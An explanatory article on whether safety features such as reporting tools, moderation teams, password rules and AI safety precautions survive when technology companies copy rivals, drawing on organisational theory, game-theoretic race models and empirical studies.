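# Whether safety features spread or are dropped when technology platforms copy competitors

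## What it means for a protection to be copied

Technology companies often copy one another's products, as Instagram did in 2016 with Snapchat's Stories, and less visible things, such as the rules on what users may post. Some parts of the original usually exist to keep people safe, like a button for reporting abuse, an age limit, or a team of reviewers. A rival can copy the product without those parts. For example, it can add live video without hiring people to watch for violence on it.

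People disagree about how competition affects protections. Some think it leads companies to drop them, because protections cost money and annoy users, and a company that keeps them when its rivals don't falls behind (a "race to the bottom"). Others think competition spreads protections, because customers and staff gradually leave a company that looks careless (a "race to the top"). A third view is that competition hardly matters, and companies add protections when a law, an advertiser or an app store requires them. These views are difficult to test against real cases because it is surprisingly hard to establish that one company copied another.

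### Protections and what can happen to them

A protection, or safety feature, is a product function, rule, default setting or staffed process that a company puts in place to reduce harm to its users or other people. Protections come in roughly three kinds.

Product functions are part of the software, such as a report button or a default setting that keeps a child's account private. Anyone with a phone can check whether a rival's app has them. Written rules are published policies, such as a ban on harassment or an AI company's promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A rival can copy a rule in an afternoon and ignore it just as easily. Staffed processes are work done by people, such as the moderators who decide which posts to remove, the wider "trust and safety" teams that write and enforce a platform's rules, and the testers who try to make an AI model misbehave.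 These processes tend to cost the most and are the least visible to outsiders.

All three kinds can add friction, meaning extra time or effort for users or the company, or lost engagement. A warning screen that makes people hesitate before sharing a post is working as intended, and it probably also reduces sharing.

When a rival copies a product, it may include a protection from the original at launch (carried), introduce it afterwards (added later), never adopt it (dropped), or display a version that doesn't work (nominal). To illustrate the coding, suppose a small app called Lantern offers live voice rooms, and a bigger company, Harbor, launches its own in March.

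| Lantern's protection | Kind | What Harbor did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button to report a speaker | Product function | Launched with the same button, and reviewers answer the reports | Carried |
| A default that stops strangers inviting children | Product function | Launched without it and switched it on in September | Added later |
| A ban on selling drugs in the rooms | Written rule | Published the ban but never told its reviewers to enforce it | Nominal |
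| Reviewers on duty overnight | Staffed process | Never hired any | Dropped |

Whether a protection counts as copied can depend on when someone checks. Someone who looked at Harbor in June would have recorded the default on invitations as dropped. On launch day, nobody outside Harbor could have distinguished the nominal ban from a real one, because the wording would have been the same.

Now suppose that Lantern dismisses its night reviewers in December. This is a fifth event, in which the originator removes its own protection, and it needs a separate entry. A journalist who compared the apps a year later would find no night reviewers at either and might conclude that Harbor had copied a product that never had them. Harbor may even have influenced Lantern, if Lantern's managers noticed that Harbor was doing without that expense.

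### Why companies imitate

*Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) provides the standard classification of motives, dividing theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, a firm copies another because it thinks the other knows something it doesn't. In rivalry-based theories, a firm copies a competitor to keep up with it, whether or not it thinks the competitor chose well.

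Lieberman and Asaba were writing about imitation in general, but the two motives seem to affect protections differently. A company that copies to learn has a reason to take the protections as well, at least if it suspects that they are part of why the original works, or that the originator learned from its own problems why they were necessary. A company that copies to keep up with competitors needs only the parts it would lose customers without. If users would leave over a missing camera filter but not over a missing night shift of reviewers, the company will copy only the filter.

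*Revisiting speed of imitation from a competitive dynamics perspective* (Balzano and Giachetti, 2026) quotes the marketing scholar Theodore Levitt, who warned in 1966 that copying cuts everyone's margins so fast that when an imitator enters the market is crucial. This time pressure also creates an obvious temptation to launch first and deal with safety afterwards, which would show up as many protections "added later".

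A company can copy some parts of a competitor's product and not others. *When mimicry leads to divergence*, a study of selective imitation among competitors, reports that older models tended to treat copying as all or nothing, which made it hard to explain why firms facing the same competitor copy different parts of its strategy. The study points to factors inside the firm, including its structure and how it makes decisions. *Reconceptualizing imitation* (2023), a review of the field, likewise lists "there is only one imitation strategy" among the assumptions that researchers should question. A company can therefore copy a product faithfully and its protections badly, perhaps because different people made the two decisions.

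### How organisations grow alike

Companies can also come to resemble each other without setting out to copy a particular rival. In *The iron cage revisited* (2000), a reprint of their 1983 article, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main source of pressure towards similar bureaucratic forms. They described three routes by which this pressure worked, which they called coercive, mimetic and normative.

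*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a handbook review of the research that followed, explains the routes in plainer terms. Coercion comes from anyone with power over the organisation, including governments and customers who buy only from suppliers with a certain certificate. An app store that refuses to list an app without a report button has the same sort of power. Organisations imitate others when they are uncertain, and they tend to pick peers who look successful or influential. Professional norms spread when people with the same training change employers and bring the same idea of proper conduct with them. For example, a trust and safety manager might move to another company and rebuild her old reporting system there.

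The professional route is easy to forget because it fits none of the three views well. The manager in that example isn't responding to competition or to a regulator's order. Boxenbaum and Jonsson also note that most researchers have studied imitation and neglected the other two routes, possibly because imitation is easier to study with statistics.

Similarity between organisations can mean that they have complied with the pressure on them or that they have converged on a common practice. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge measured both in a study of British public organisations, described by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, and found a lot of compliance but much less convergence. Two platforms could likewise both obey a law on children's safety and still have quite different protections.

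### Adopting the form without the practice

The idea behind the "nominal" outcome appears in *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes and written policies) from what its members do all day. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many structures, including safety programmes, because society regards them as proper. Having the structure brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it works. When it interferes with efficient work, the organisation keeps it for show but doesn't follow it in practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. As a result, organisations in the same industry can have similar formal structures and still work quite differently.

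They did not think this happens equally everywhere. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a car maker has less room for pretence than a school, whose product is much harder to judge. By the same reasoning, a report button is easy to check, like a car, while the quality of the response to a report is hard to judge, like an education. Nominal protections should therefore be found mostly among written rules and staffed processes.

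Later research suggests when decoupling is likely. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite work by Westphal and Zajac on long-term pay plans for chief executives, which found that companies that adopted the plans late, under pressure to conform, were less likely than early adopters to carry them out. Other studies in their review link decoupling to strong coercion and to distrust of whoever applies it. If this holds for technology companies, outside pressure that gets them to adopt a protection may also lead them to adopt it in name only. Monitoring seems to make decoupling less likely. Marquis and Qian, also in the review, found that companies were reluctant to decouple when they had close ties to a government that might be watching.

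Not all of this is fraud. Meyer and Rowan thought that committed staff often make things work informally behind a structure that makes little sense, and they called the resulting good faith "in no way fraudulent". A platform with a useless official process may still have a few conscientious people who deal with the worst reports.

### What outsiders can't see

The known cases are a skewed sample for testing the three views because they come to light through the news. A protection makes the news when its absence hurts someone, when a company publicizes it, or when a regulator gets involved. Reporters have nothing to write about when a rival quietly copies a dull but useful safeguard, or quietly drops one without visible harm. Counting the known cases therefore can't show how often protections survive copying in general.

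Internal protections are also hard to observe. An outsider can't count the reviewers on a night shift or read their instructions unless a lawsuit, a leak or a disclosure law reveals this information. Meyer and Rowan would expect companies to prefer this, because they propose that organisations of this kind try to minimise inspection by outsiders and by their own managers. So when there is no public evidence of a staffed process, calling it "dropped" is only a guess.

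The third difficulty is that two companies may act alike because both are responding to the same event. This is the most serious difficulty, because better access would not remove it.

### Telling imitation from a common cause

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) begins with the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? It lists six reasons someone might answer yes. The friend's example may have inspired him. The two may have become friends because both like thrills, in which case neither influences the other. Or both may be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it is collapsing and jumping is safer than staying.

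The distinction matters in practice because holding the friend back will tend to keep the other person on the bridge only if there is real influence. Likewise, persuading one platform to adopt a protection will lead its rivals to adopt it only if they are copying. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when people form ties because of traits the researcher can't observe, observation alone cannot separate influence from those shared traits without strong extra assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls the bridge version of the problem environmental confounding, in which people with ties to each other also tend to share surroundings that affect them all. Both problems arise with rival technology companies, which hire from the same pool, sell to the same advertisers, and face questions from the same legislators.

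Researchers can easily mistake a shared response to the same event for imitation. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that also brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen's clients left in large numbers, and a 2006 study by Jensen found that a client was more likely to leave when others had done so, which he interpreted as imitation. *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism* (Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, 2021) points out that Andersen was failing and its clients had little choice but to leave.

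Barnett and colleagues tested where Andersen's clients went next, which the collapse did not decide. They examined whether 527 companies that moved from Andersen to one of the four remaining big auditors chose one that already worked for their close rivals, as imitation would predict. They found no sign of imitation. If an auditor already had one of a company's smaller rivals as a client, the odds of the company choosing it were about 17.5% lower, perhaps because companies feared that secrets would leak. That result meets only the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance, and choosing an auditor is very different from protecting users, but the method is useful for studying platforms too. If a law requires platforms to check users' ages, two platforms both doing so is not evidence of copying. If the law leaves the method open and the second platform picks the same unusual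 method as the first, imitation becomes a much more likely explanation, unless both bought it from the same supplier.

Most cases lack such clear evidence of copying, so it has to be inferred from cruder signs. The most obvious is order, since a copier has to move second. But order alone proves little. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and a person's past behaviour still predicted what their neighbours did later.

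Timing also helps show whether a protection was copied. To separate deliberate imitation from accidental likeness, Balzano and Giachetti require a clear target and a measurable lag, among other conditions. If two companies introduce the same protection within days of a scandal, the scandal is the more likely cause. Copying looks more plausible when one company follows the other after several months in which nothing else happened that would explain the change. Very short gaps should also count against copying, because a complicated feature that appears a week after a rival's was almost certainly already in development.

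When people explain candidly why they adopted a protection, their reasons can show whether it was copied, even when timing can't. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (Kiene, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 40 leaders of online communities about where their rules came from. Several who ran servers in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites, said they had copied the rules of mastodon.social, one of the oldest and largest servers. Some had taken another server's entire rule set and never changed it. They wanted to look responsible to other administrators, who could cut them off from the network. Someone who read only the rules might have guessed that all these servers had faced the same problems with their users.

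Companies are seldom so frank, and they write press releases for other purposes. Managers may not even know whether they have copied something. Levitt observed that they "often mistake innovation for what is really imitation". Internal emails that come out in court are probably better evidence than anything a company says at a launch.

The last sign of copying, and perhaps the best, is adoption where there is no outside pressure. If one country's law requires a protection and a company introduces it only there, the law explains it. If a rival then introduces the same protection in countries with no such law, there must be another reason, though it may only be that a single worldwide version is cheaper to run. Interviews by Kiene and colleagues offer a rough comparison of this sort. Leaders of Reddit forums, fan-run wikis and Fediverse servers all borrowed rules, but only the Fediverse leaders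 described copying purely to look legitimate. Any Fediverse administrator can block another server, and that threat was the reason for the copying, so a case can involve both imitation and outside pressure.

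## The case that rivalry strips protections

Rivalry can lead two companies to drop a protection that both want to keep, even when each knows the other wants to keep it. Neither has to be careless or greedy for this to happen, as a small table of profits can show.

### Why both companies drop it

Suppose Lantern and Harbor, the invented voice apps, have grown to the same size. Both companies pay reviewers to check every new speaker before letting them into a room, and new speakers have to wait for the check. Each company is deciding whether to keep it. The figures are yearly profits in millions of dollars, with Lantern's first.

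| | Harbor keeps the check | Harbor drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern keeps the check | 10 and 10 | 7 and 12 |
| Lantern drops the check | 12 and 7 | 8 and 8 |

If Harbor keeps the check, Lantern earns 10 by keeping its own and 12 by dropping it, because it saves the wages and attracts speakers who are tired of waiting at Harbor. If Harbor drops the check, Lantern earns 7 by keeping its own and 8 by dropping it. Lantern does better by dropping the check either way, so its managers don't need to guess what Harbor will do. Harbor's managers face the same figures and come to the same conclusion. Both companies drop the check and earn 8 each, when they could have earned 10 each if both had kept it.

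The extra customers who made dropping the check attractive were going to come from the other company, and once both have dropped it, neither gains them. Profits end up lower than at the start, perhaps because abuse in the rooms puts some people off voice chat altogether. (The table leaves out the harm to the people on the receiving end of that abuse.)

This is a prisoner's dilemma, which neither company can fix alone. If Lantern brought back the check and Harbor didn't, Lantern's profit would fall from 8 to 7. An informal promise from Harbor wouldn't help much, because if Lantern believed it, Lantern would still earn most without the check.

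Real companies compete for years, so both may be able to keep the check. Suppose each keeps it as long as the other does, and drops it for good if the other drops it. Harbor would then gain 2 in the year it dropped the check and lose 2 in every later year, so it should keep the check if it gives next year's profit more than half the weight of this year's. But Lantern can retaliate only if it notices the change, and staffed processes are the hardest protections to see from outside. If the view is right, they should be among the first protections dropped.

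### What strict password rules cost a website

The table is based on the assumption that a protection loses the company customers or engagement. Password rules are a good test of this because anyone can look them up and almost everyone finds them annoying.

In *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, Florêncio and Herley (2010) compared the password rules of 75 American websites, including shops, social networks, banks, universities and government agencies. They measured each site's strictness by the weakest password it would accept, multiplying the minimum length by the base-2 logarithm of the number of characters to choose from. A six-digit PIN scores 6 × log₂10, about 19.9 bits. Eight characters with uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits score 47.6 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker might need.

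The sites with the most to protect did not have the strictest password rules. Facebook, then with 400 million users, accepted a six-digit PIN. PayPal, the favourite target of phishers, accepted any eight digits, while the American weather service required twelve characters of three kinds and a new password every 180 days. Neither the number of users nor the value of what the password protected explained these differences. Signs that a site competed for visitors explained them much better.

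| Feature of the site | Median strictness with it | Median strictness without it |
|---|---|---|
| Carries advertising | 19.9 bits | 41.4 bits |
| Buys search ads for its own name (busiest sites left out) | 28.8 bits | 41.4 bits |
| Users could choose another provider | 19.9 bits | 41.5 bits |

Florêncio and Herley concluded that most organisations have security staff who ask for stricter password rules, but only some have colleagues who lose money when a customer can't log in. At Amazon, those colleagues push back hard. Universities face less of this pressure because a student who hates the password rules can't go elsewhere.

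This fits the premise of the payoff table quite well, but it covers only one point in time, so it can't show that any site loosened its rules because a rival had. Most of the strict sites also belonged to universities and government agencies, which differ from Amazon in many other ways. For example, they may have faced more pressure from official password guidelines.

*A Second Look at Password Composition Policies in the Wild* (Mayer, Kirchner and Volkamer, 2017) revisited 70 of the sites in January 2016 and added 67 German ones. In both countries, sites whose users had a choice still had weaker rules. But the American rules had become stricter over those six years, with 37 sites tightening them and only eight relaxing them. If competition were steadily stripping this protection away, the rules should have become looser. Georgia Tech's *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*,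 a later and much larger survey, found stronger rules at top-ranked sites than at lower-ranked ones, roughly the reverse of the 2010 pattern. It also found that 12% of sites accepted a single-character password, in many cases because of a default setting in their software framework, which looks more like neglect than a response to rivals.

A bigger problem with using the password study as evidence of a race to the bottom is that Florêncio and Herley thought the extra strictness was mostly useless. A site that locks an account for a day after three wrong guesses can withstand a century of guessing at a six-digit PIN, and users hardly notice the lock unless they forget their password. So the competitive sites seem to have avoided an annoying protection and relied on less annoying ones that worked. Competition to reduce friction makes people less safe only when a company can't provide the same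 safety with less friction.

### What happens when toxic posts disappear

Abusive posts may be part of the reason people stay on a site. If so, a company that succeeds in removing the posts will lose some of its users' attention, whatever method it uses.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this without the platforms' help. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments for 391 randomly chosen participants, and it continued for six weeks. An algorithm scored each text from 0 to 1, estimating the share of human raters who would call it toxic, and the extension hid everything above 0.3. The posts underneath moved up to fill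 the gap, so a casual user was unlikely to notice.

The extension hid about 7% of the posts and comments these users would otherwise have seen. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, about 9% less, and Facebook had 27% fewer chances to show them an advertisement. On Twitter, advertisements fell by 6% and people opened the site less often, but the change in time spent was too small to distinguish from chance. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect.

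The users also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing, mostly on other social media such as Reddit. This is probably the most important number in the study for the payoff table, because a platform that removes more abuse than its rivals seems to lose some of its users' time, and the rivals seem to get some of it.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate a modest loss of about $440 in advertising revenue for Facebook and Twitter combined, across all the users in the study. They note that a platform could make up the difference if advertisers paid more to appear on a cleaner site. The extension also worked only on computers, though participants reported doing more than half of their Facebook and Twitter browsing there. Still, the experiment is better evidence than the password study because it randomly assigned which users had posts hidden, which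 leaves less room for other explanations.

### The race to build AI

In the voice-chat example, the company that keeps its check still earns 7. The argument is more worrying if the loser gets almost nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI and only one can win.

In the model, each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. The team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. When e is 1, losing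 is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it is also slightly more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), where the chance of disaster is 1 − s, or 1 − μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, no team has a reason to cut safety.

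Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. If e is 1 and μ is 2, so that capability counts for up to twice as much as precautions, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

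More teams usually means more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot compared with precautions. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

The effect of knowledge is more surprising. The race is safest when everyone is ignorant. If all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety according to its lead over the second team, so a close race leaves it almost no room for precautions. (When enmity is low and precautions matter a lot, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but ignorance is never worse than either.)

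Unlike the voice-chat companies, the teams in this model suffer from the disaster they cause, but they still cut their precautions because of how much they mind losing. Lowering enmity, the model's measure of how much they mind, to 0.5 cuts the risk with five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%. The model is therefore a strong argument that rivalry strips protections in a race with one prize, but a much weaker one for markets where the second-place company still makes a decent profit.

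The teams also choose their safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, they race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but there is a stable outcome in which the leader pauses until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pausing can happen. Self-interest can therefore lead firms to hold back, provided the danger to them is large enough.

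Fudenberg and Koh also come to nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The difference probably comes from timing. A team that chooses once can use information about its rivals only to decide how much safety to give up, while a firm that can respond later can also use it to deter cheating. AI companies watch each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model seems closer to their situation. There is more agreement about the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

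Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people actually do, which none of these models shows. Pairs of participants raced over at least five rounds. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which describes language models playing the same game, points out that the unsafe move pays more in any single round whatever the rival does, just as dropping the check does for Lantern.

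Participants often chose the unsafe move, even in the 90% group. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. A participant's general attitude to risk didn't predict much either. Looking through the data afterwards, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to play unsafe just after their opponent had done so, and that players who had fallen behind did it more than players who were ahead. These later findings are more tentative because nobody predicted them. They suggest that people copy a rival's carelessness, but people were also more likely to switch to safe play after an opponent's safe move, so they may copy caution as well.

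### Who holds the view now

Many people who make this argument today are writing about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI's dangers, describes a company that spends less on safety and rivals who feel they have to match it. As in the Lantern and Harbor story, all of them end up spending less than they would like, and their positions in the race hardly change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a company in a fierce race will put most of its human and AI labour into making its systems more capable, leaving less for safety research.

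*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) focuses more on who wins the race. If precautions take time, developers willing to drop them may well finish first. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do roughly any intellectual task a person can), several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. On this account, one such project is enough to put pressure on the others.

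A binding agreement is an obvious way out of a prisoner's dilemma. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that American competition law may discourage AI companies from making one, since two rivals who agree to delay a product can look like a cartel. Felstead also quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised that if a careful project was close to success, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

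The heads of AI companies sometimes talk as though competition prevents them from slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, but one obstacle is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. A chief executive can blame competition sincerely or as a convenient excuse, and critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Competitive pressure might also explain Anthropic's 2026 change to its safety policy and the cuts to trust and safety teams at social media companies, though either could have had other causes.

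### When the argument fails

In the payoff table, Lantern drops the check because it earns more without it whatever Harbor does. If a regulator fined any company 3 for dropping the check, Lantern would earn 9 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it when Harbor keeps it, or 5 and 7 when Harbor drops it. Both companies would then keep the check. With a fine of 1.5, each company would do best by doing the opposite of the other, so the market could end up with one strict app and one lax one. Losing customers over the dropped check has the same effect as a fine. The argument therefore holds only if users don't see or value the protection enough to leave, most of the harm falls on other people, and penalties are weak.

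The evidence on users is mixed. Visitors to a website can see its password rules, and the 2010 study suggests that they value convenience more. The toxic-content experiment can't settle the matter, because users didn't know that their feed was cleaner and so had no chance to prefer it. In a separate survey of 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, but there were signs that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again. Swearing made no such difference. People can click on something and still wish it weren't there, so a company that judges a protection by lost clicks will probably underestimate how much its users want it.

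Passwords don't support the assumption that the harm falls on others, because the main victim of a weak password is usually the person who chose it. Toxic posts fit that assumption much better. In the browser experiment, when people saw less abuse, the average toxicity of their own posts fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so part of the benefit went to whoever read those posts.

A later experiment suggests an even wider gap between viewers and everyone else. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and found that hiding toxic posts increased viewers' symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. It also made them lonelier, perhaps because the hidden posts had often come from people they knew. Hiding the same share of harmless posts at random had no such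 effect. This is a single surprising result, too little to rely on yet. But if it holds up, the people who gain from this protection are mainly the targets of abuse, who may not even use the platform, and the users whose attention the platform sells have little reason to ask for it.

Trout (2025), who works at an AI insurance company, concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that ordinary market discipline of AI companies is weakest for catastrophes. When a product injures its own buyers, they can sue and shop elsewhere, so the company has two reasons to be careful. When an accident mainly hurts outsiders, the buyers may not care, and then only the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to be careful. A lawsuit can't take more than the company has, so a firm worth $10 billion loses the same amount whether it does $10 billion of damage or $500 billion.

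Neither study tested penalties directly, but the banks in the password study offer the closest evidence. American rules limited a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they reported it within two days, so the bank paid for most of the damage. Yet the financial sites had a median password strictness of only 31 bits, well below that of the universities. The risk of large losses didn't lead the banks to require strict passwords, though it may have given them a good reason to invest in fraud detection that customers never see.

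## The case that rivalry spreads protections

In the payoff table, Lantern and Harbor drop their check on new speakers because a company that drops it alone gains business from the other. But if users can see the check, perhaps as a badge beside each speaker's name, and some of them care about it, a company that drops it alone loses some of those users to the other app, along with $3 million of yearly profit. The company that drops the check then earns $9 million a year instead of $12 million, and the one that keeps it earns $10 million instead of $7 million.

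| | Harbor keeps the check | Harbor drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern keeps the check | 10 and 10 | 10 and 9 |
| Lantern drops the check | 9 and 10 | 8 and 8 |

Each company now earns more by keeping the check, whatever the other does. With the new figures, a protection could also spread. If neither company has the check, each earns 8. Lantern can raise its profit to 10 by introducing it, and Harbor, which then earns 9, can get 10 by copying Lantern.

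This depends on how much business, m, moves to the rival. A company that drops the check while its rival keeps it earns 12 − m, so keeping the check is more profitable whatever the rival does only if m is above 2. Losing customers works like a regulator's fine, except that a fine also works on a company with no competitors, whose unhappy customers have nowhere else to go.

### Facebook's promises on privacy

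Facebook's early years are a well-documented example of competition on trust. By 2006 MySpace was the most visited website in the United States, but the press blamed it for sexual assaults, suicides and murders, and many parents thought it unsafe. MySpace profiles were public by default. Srinivasan (2019) argued in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* that Facebook used privacy to win users from MySpace. Because both networks were free, a newcomer had to compete on quality rather than price.

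Facebook at first admitted only people with a university email address, and by default it showed a profile only to the user's friends and classmates. The defaults mattered because hardly anyone changes them. Srinivasan cites a study of more than 4,000 students on Facebook, of whom 1.2% had changed their privacy settings. Facebook's first privacy policy also promised never to collect private information with cookies.

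A cookie is a small file that a website leaves on a visitor's computer so it can recognise the computer later. A newspaper can read only its own cookies, so it can't follow its readers to another paper's website. A social network can follow people across other websites that install its code, such as a Like button, because the code contacts the network's server whenever someone opens the page. Facebook knew its users' real names, so it could have linked each visit to a person.

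According to Srinivasan, Facebook tried to go back on its promise in 2007 and again in 2010, and failed both times because users still had alternatives. The 2007 attempt, called Beacon, displayed people's purchases on other websites in the Facebook news feed. Facebook let them opt out after a public backlash. Later, Facebook's competitors left the market and it passed a billion users. Bloomberg's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy* recounts that in 2014 Facebook changed its policy to let it use people's web activity to target advertisements.

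The order of events can't prove that competition restrained Facebook, but the company's internal messages offer further evidence. Some are quoted in the complaint in State of New York et al. v. Facebook, an antitrust case that dozens of American states brought in December 2020. In the summer of 2011, Facebook was planning to stop users from "untagging" themselves, or removing their names from photos other people had posted. Google had just launched a competing network, Google+. One Facebook executive wrote that "IF ever there was a time to AVOID controversy", it was while the world was comparing the two. He recommended saving controversial changes "until the direct competitive comparisons begin to die down", and Facebook kept the untag option.

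The executive recommended a delay, and the states allege that Facebook's restraint ended after Google+ failed. In 2016, for example, Facebook launched a tool that took people through some of their privacy settings. When people used it to make their settings stricter, Facebook discontinued it. Its head of growth explained that it felt "like a bad idea" to point people to an area where the company was "not buttoned up".

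These messages are good evidence that a rival can make a company keep a protection, at least while people are comparing the two products. They are weaker evidence that privacy made Facebook successful, because the states also credit its features and higher quality. The dates don't fit perfectly either, because the states' examples of weakened protections include broader tracking that Facebook's privacy policy already allowed by 2011, the year Google+ arrived.

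There is also little sign of copying in this story. Srinivasan writes that MySpace made little or no effort to address worries about privacy, and it lost its users to a company that did. Privacy spread because the more private company grew, rather than through imitation. This made its spread fragile, because the protection depended on a single company's policy.

### Fingerprints that rivals share

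A protection should spread more easily if copying it takes almost no work. A company also has little to gain by dropping one that runs unnoticed on software someone else has already written.

The detection of known images of child sexual abuse comes close to this. In 2009 the researcher Hany Farid and Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, which calculates a string of numbers from a picture, called a fingerprint or "hash". A slightly altered copy, such as a resized one, has nearly the same fingerprint. Nonprofits such as the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation keep databases of fingerprints from known abuse images. A platform compares the fingerprint of each picture that a user uploads with the database, and blocks the picture if there is a match. Its staff don't need to see or store the original image. But the method recognises only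 images that are already in the database.

Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, recounts that Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. PhotoDNA was ready-made and nobody disputed the harm it addressed, yet it did not reach all three companies until 2016.

Social media companies were more reluctant to build a similar database of terrorist material. People disagree about what counts as terrorism, and one technology executive predicted that governments "would all come knocking". But after attacks in Paris and Brussels, European legislators threatened a law, and by the end of 2016 the companies had announced a database. An industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), runs it. The companies promised to expand GIFCT after a gunman livestreamed a massacre in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. Douek reports that the expanded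 system was later credited with keeping a livestreamed shooting in Halle, Germany, from going viral.

Small companies probably gain the most from sharing. YouTube spent more than $100 million on its software for detecting copyright violations, which no start-up could afford. Mariusz Żurawek was running a content-sharing site called JustPaste.it by himself when ISIS supporters began using it for propaganda, and he struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. Joining GIFCT gave him a way to remove terrorist propaganda without removing everything in Arabic.

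Large companies have a selfish reason to help spread protections, because abuse moves to wherever the rules are weakest, and a company with lax rivals gets less out of its own protections. When the messaging app Telegram removed a number of ISIS accounts, their users moved to an app called Riot. When Riot removed them too, they moved to TamTam, which was smaller and less able to respond. Pinterest acted against false claims about vaccines, but its users could still link to the same claims on other sites.

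It is debatable whether any of this counts as rivalry. Douek points out that the companies could have competed to build the best detection software, but chose to cooperate. The databases show that protections can spread among rivals, but not that rivalry is the cause, and the terrorism database seems to owe a lot to the threatened law. Competition can still push companies to do more than they have agreed to. When Facebook left up a doctored video that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi appear drunk, YouTube took it down and won public credit for doing so.

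### The race to the top

A company may also try to start a race to the top by adopting a protection first. Anthropic hoped to do this with its Responsible Scaling Policy, as it explained when it published the third version (Anthropic, 2026). The original policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards.

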